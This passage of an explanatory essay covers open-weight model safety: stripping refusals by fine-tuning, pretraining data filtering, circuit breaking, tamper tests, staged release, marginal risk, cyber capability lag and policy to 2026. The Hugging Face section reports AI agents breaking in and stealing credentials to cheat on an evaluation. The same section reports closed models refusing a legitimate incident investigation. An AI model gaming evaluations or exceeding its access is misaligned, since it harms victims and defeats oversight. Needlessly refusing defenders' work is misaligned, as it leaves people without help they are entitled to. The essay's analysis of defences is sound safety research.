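Z.ai could now add filters to its API, but anyone could keep using the weights from June without them. CAISI notes that people who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. GLM-5.2 had so few safeguards to begin with that publishing its weights removed little existing protection. To measure the effect of openness, researchers would need to compare the developer's service for a well-protected model with a downloaded copy.

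Training an open-weight model to refuse is still useful, because many people use such models through a hosting company without modifying them. Refusals can deter a casual user, even though they do little against someone with technical skill and a plan.

### Removing hazardous text before training

Nobody can make a model recall facts it never learned, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried removing text about dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and dangerous uses) before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the same architecture as EleutherAI's Pythia 6.9B.

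The filter has two stages. First, a program checks each document against a list of terms that Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this check and needed no further review. A small classifier can then judge the documents that contain two or more of the terms. It should let through harmless documents, such as a school textbook that mentions pathogens several times. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

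O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the stricter version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that failed the first check. This removed 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of the smaller set used in the last phase. The milder version used the classifier only in the last phase, where it discarded 4.96% of the documents.

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but measure knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The test is flawed, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered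 models showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, although removing so much text may have effects that these benchmarks miss.

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. In earlier tests, safeguards added after pre-training lasted several hundred steps at most.

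This isn't much in absolute terms. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be harder. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless substitutes for the dangerous material. But nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need, and a larger model might need less if it learns more from each document.

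The filter also fails when the information is in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the right abstract. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up much of what the filter removed. This may help an attacker less than it seems, since a person who can find the paper can also read it, but a model might explain the paper to someone who couldn't follow it alone. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that nobody has tested whether a large model without the background knowledge also searches less well on realistic tasks.

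Replacing true information with false information did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with errors, and added the false versions to the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The team suspects that even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing which answer looked right.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It cut several biology datasets by about half and reused GPT-4o's filter for weapons-related text. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. The two did about equally well on biology. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it, because a fact that appears in 100 documents will still appear in about 50. The two models also differ in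 other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Hazardous biology makes up a small part of the training data and has its own vocabulary. A model can write essays or debug programs without detailed knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best for precise facts like these, which come from relatively few documents. It has worked less well against toxic language. In two other studies from 2025, models whose developers had filtered out toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. A model can be abusive without specialist knowledge, and it may need some exposure to abuse to recognise it.

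Most of the knowledge needed for hacking is knowledge of programming. Suppose a program copies a user's name into memory without checking its length. A long enough name will overwrite whatever is stored next to it. Programmers need to understand this mistake to fix it, and attackers can learn to exploit it from the same textbook, bug report or corrected code. Filtering all such text out of the training data would also make the model worse at writing secure software. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and note that filtering seems to give more durable protection when it covers a whole field rather than a niche topic. For hacking, the whole field would include much of programming, which is one of the main things people use these models for.

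Tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, show how much the skills for attacking and administering computer systems overlap. The security company Irregular put the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). During the attacks, it wrote and repaired scripts, operated remote desktops and coordinated work on several machines, as a system administrator might.

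In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory. A model that can recall the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. To prevent this, a filter would have to remove the open-source programs from the training data. In some runs, though, the recalled code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

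A developer can at least avoid training a model specifically for hacking. Z.ai instead had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders want that skill too, and it is unclear how much worse the model would be at it without the practice.

### Training a model to resist changes

Filtering has to happen before training, which is no use to a developer who already has a finished model. Several methods instead train the finished model to withstand later changes. One of the better-tested ones, circuit breaking, uses a set of harmless texts and a set of harmful ones. If $a$ stands for the model's original activations on a text and $a'$ for its new ones, the training reduces, in simplified form,

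$$\underbrace{\lVert a' - a \rVert^2}_{\text{harmless texts}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\max\big(0, \cos(a', a)\big)}_{\text{harmful texts}}.$$

The first term keeps the activations on harmless texts unchanged. The second pushes the activations on harmful texts away from their original direction until the cosine similarity between the new and original activations is zero. The model should then work normally on most subjects but process harmful ones badly.

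Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the version that hid the answer options. But when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents could remove the safeguard without meaning to.

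TAR, a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, was designed to address this problem by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the model so that they fail. Independent tests by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025 found that it held up poorly under further training. It also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison, partly because it also takes a lot of compute and is delicate to run.

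Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the field. People who propose a defence often report that it survives training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best result Casper and colleagues know of in independent tests is several hundred steps. Some of the original claims may be less exaggerated than they look, because each step can use many examples. With 16 examples per step, as in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, 500 steps would use 8,000 examples. The outcome also depends on the attack's settings, and a team that tries only a few can easily overestimate its own defence.

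A likely reason for these failures is that training after pre-training changes a model only superficially. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's existing abilities, and that further training can quickly revive those abilities. Filtering avoids this problem because the model never acquires the ability.

Circuit breaking still did better than filtering in the test with abstracts, where models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined the two defences, which gave the broadest protection against single attacks. None of their models withstood an attack that combined further training with a prompt that included the relevant abstract.

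### Testing the worst case before release

Developers often report how frequently a new model refuses unsafe requests. For an open-weight model, that rate describes only the released version, and a determined attacker might use a modified one. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues compared their strengthened version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its category for models that could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, a model is rated High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

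On OpenAI's own biology tests, the strengthened gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It generally beat other open-weight models, though often narrowly. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. It scored below o3 in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology, but would not substantially advance the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

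OpenAI strengthened only its own model. The other three would probably have improved with the same treatment, so the study may overstate how much gpt-oss added. It may also understate the danger, because a better attack could succeed next year, when the weights will still be available. OpenAI also judged its own product, although SecureBio's tests provide some outside evidence.

Even so, few developers have done as much. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. They also list other changes to test, including pruning, merging and quantisation. The tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 above don't fill the gap. Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3, which refused none of the tasks, and the results don't show how much more capable further training could make the model.

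### Releasing in stages

A developer can also keep control for longer by delaying the release of the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to do more safety testing, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it would lose control once the weights were public. A delay gives partners time to look for flaws in their own software, and the developer may find a problem while it can still change the model.

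GLM-5.3 still did not have strong safeguards after the two weeks. In September, Anthropic said that relatively simple techniques could bypass them, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Anthropic's tests, the model produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos. Anthropic is a competitor, but its claim about the safeguards is consistent with Irregular's finding that the model refused nothing. The two companies differ mainly in who can use their models. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

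Casper and colleagues discuss some technical options that fall between a hosted service and a full release. One is split deployment, in which the user's computer runs some of the layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can still refuse service, but the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which is slow. An attacker might also reconstruct the layers on the server, and researchers don't know how hard this would be for a large model.

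Hardware locking would let a model run only on approved secure chips, which many users don't have. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so people could run a model without being able to read its weights, but only the developer could prepare their inputs. Current homomorphic encryption systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, fewer than GPT-2 small has. Both methods would also prevent much of the research that open weights make possible.

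After a full release, developers and researchers can still try to trace a model. Some software watermarks text as the model generates it, but users can switch that software off. Other watermarks are built into the weights and are harder to remove. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to judge whether one descends from the other. These techniques can't prevent misuse, but they could help investigators identify which release a harmful model came from.

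## Weighing the safety costs and benefits of release

A developer who publishes weights has to assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals. Whether the release is dangerous then depends on what people could already do without it. If a model explains how to pick a lock, it adds little to the manuals and videos that already exist. The part a release does add is its marginal risk:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{risk with the release} - \text{risk without it}.$$

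### Estimating what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, recommend estimating the added risk from open release for one kind of misuse at a time. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily new defences could counter that risk, and states the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They point out, for instance, that open language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the public internet. The paper's 25 authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that favour open release.

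One case is the use of image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The attackers are mostly individuals or online groups who target people they know or public figures. People have long used Photoshop for this, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing defences mainly limit distribution. For example, a non-profit coordinates the removal of known images from several platforms.

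Open image models add to this risk because people can fine-tune them to depict a particular person. Once somebody shares the tuned model, using it takes far less skill than Photoshop. A closed developer can block such requests, while users of an open model can bypass its guardrails. New defences are difficult because many of these models run on a laptop or phone and nobody can recall them, though websites can still remove the tuned models and the pictures. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable, citing several incidents of harm to people. Their analysis assumes that people will keep misusing the old models even if later ones are safer.

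Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about using language models to find flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and the paper's authors knew of no case in which an attacker had succeeded with an open model. Defenders can use the same tools and have better access to their own systems. But this conclusion dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders will keep their lead in tools and that better models will not shift the advantage to attackers. Both assumptions need checking against the models of 2026.

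### The rising baseline

If each developer compares its model with those already available, the baseline rises with every release. Write $R_k$ for the total risk after release $k$. Then

$$R_n - R_0 = (R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1) + \dots + (R_n - R_{n-1}).$$

Every term on the right can be small while the total on the left is large. Suppose each release increases the number of people who can carry out some attack by 5%. No single release looks alarming, but after 15 releases the number has doubled. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how this could happen. The company judged that the model might add a little to what other open-weight models could do in biology, and the next developer can include gpt-oss among the models it compares against.

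A developer deciding whether to release one model has to use the current baseline, because withholding the weights would not remove the models that other people have already downloaded. A government also needs to know the total effect of open releases, which it can measure against a fixed point such as what people could do with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline. OpenAI also judged gpt-oss against its fixed "High" category, which does not change when a rival releases a model.

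The reply is weaker when several companies are about to release similar models. Each can say the others would publish anyway, even though together they could have prevented the increase in risk. A fixed limit avoids this problem only if developers still respect it after a rival has crossed it.

### What the cyber lag gives defenders

If open-weight models trail closed ones, defenders who can use the closed models get some warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking skills in July 2026. The table summarises the results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

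| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated attack on a network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gives the overall lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model, which did worse on the network than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also have no defenders watching for intruders, so success in them doesn't mean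 a model could break into a well-protected company.

Price may matter as much as the lag. On the tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

The closed models in the table all appeared by February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI's July figures can't show how long open-weight models will take to match them. Later evidence is mixed. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models. Yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos in Anthropic's own tests.

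Suppose a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws appears in January and an open-weight equivalent in May. Software makers with early access can use those four months to find flaws in their products and release fixes. A hospital that takes six months to install a fix will be exposed for at least two months, and a device that nobody updates will stay exposed. The delay also does little for an organisation that can't get access to the closed model, or whose requests the model refuses. Meanwhile, attackers may find ways to misuse the closed model.

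### The novice trial and documented misuse

The best direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

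So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The results are reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. They are less informative about trained biologists, or about the open-weight models of late 2026, which are more capable than any model in the trial.

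Sexual images are the clearest documented harm from open weights. There is less evidence of harm in cybersecurity. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands and then ran them on infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. A programmer could have written the commands in advance, since they collected system details and documents, so the model probably added little. The malware also accessed Qwen through a hosted service, which could have blocked it. A month later the security company ESET reported finding ransomware built on gpt-oss-20b, which turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

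Known cases of misuse are a poor basis for comparing the safety of open and closed models. Anthropic monitors its customers' accounts, which allowed it to report in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. Nobody monitors an open model running on a private computer in this way, so a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

### Hugging Face's investigation

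Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to investigate an attack on itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing and let them run code on one of its machines. From there they stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but it reported no sign that they had tampered with public models.

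The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the attack. Staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. This required submitting the attacker's commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

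Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Analysis agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company, as using an API would have. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical account, in which investigators used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the instructions that the attackers had split up and encrypted.

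Hugging Face did not know at first that the agents were OpenAI's. The agents had broken in to find secret information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models to investigate when the two companies' security teams made contact. The attack was carried out by closed models, and other closed models refused to help investigate it. Hugging Face used an open model whose lack of refusals had looked like a hazard when SaferAI tested it.

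The marginal benefit is smaller than this suggests. Hugging Face could have used closed models if their developers had already approved it as a defender, and The Record reports that OpenAI later gave it this access, without the restrictive filters. But approved access depends on the provider and would send the attacker's data outside the company. Hugging Face also had the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, which many smaller victims lack. The company recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

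Still, the case contradicts Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders will have better tools than attackers, because this defender could not access the best tools for a few days in July.

### The letter of July 2026 and its critics

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Microsoft published an open letter supporting open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories on 2 August, and a note on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives more than 270 a day later. The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, which was added later. Many have a commercial interest, since open models increase demand for chips and cloud services.

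The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that release carries real risks, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find and fix more vulnerabilities. They also argue that limiting advanced AI to a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves a critical technology with a few providers.

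The American government had just given an example of such dependence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by requiring a licence before any foreign person could use them. The order came in an unpublished letter, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model in this way. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, blamed the closed laboratories, saying they wanted the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

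Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it appeared, the company published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. He described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop hackers or terrorists, because they are unlikely to operate through legitimate American businesses. He proposed three measures instead: keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation of American models, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The first two would also help Anthropic commercially. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese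 open models.

Amodei disagrees with the signatories mainly about who gains from wide access. A software maker that finds a flaw can correct it for every user. But in biology, he fears, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. A vaccine campaign takes years even if it goes well, so a lag of a few months would hardly help. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. Tests can show what a model can do, but they can't easily show whether attackers or defenders will make better use of it. For an open-weight model, they would also have to cover modified versions.

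Other critics doubt that developers should publish the most capable models at all. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that, for some highly capable models, the risks of open release could soon outweigh the benefits, and suggested other ways to get those benefits, such as giving selected researchers access. The weakness of current safeguards supports their argument, but only for models that would be seriously dangerous without those safeguards.

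Open release also spreads control less widely than its supporters sometimes suggest. Anyone can modify Kimi K3, for example, but very few companies could train its successor. Kapoor and colleagues expect open release to help companies that build on the models, but not to reduce concentration among chip makers and computing providers.

### Law and policy up to December 2026

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024 that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act if the risks grew.

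In January 2025 the department introduced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. Published weights were exempt. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one. Each larger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. The department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

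The European Union's AI Act is more lenient towards open models unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers who publish the weights and basic technical information under a free licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires for other general-purpose models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public, although reporting incidents is harder when users run private copies.

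Engineers estimate training computation as six operations per active parameter per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25},$$

well over the threshold. DeepSeek V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, a third of the threshold, although it was the more capable model on many tests. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

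In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for a voluntary programme in which companies submit advanced models for government review. On 4 August officials told American companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government had little reason to expect Chinese developers to volunteer, but the exclusion means that it reviews models their developers can still withdraw and omits open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The programme's rules were still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

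American policy on Chinese models is less settled. In a November report, Republicans on two House committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on them. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August. He finds the Republicans' report vague about specific security risks but agrees with its recommendation that the United States develop better open models.

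The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models but had not restricted that use by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. On 24 November, a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

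China may limit the supply of open-weight models first. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on advanced AI technology. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the technical criteria include training with $10^{26}$ operations, having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.78 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. Chinese companies could still offer many services abroad through an API. The consultation ran until 15 November, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, so developers are unsure whether they may post their next model's weights on a public website.
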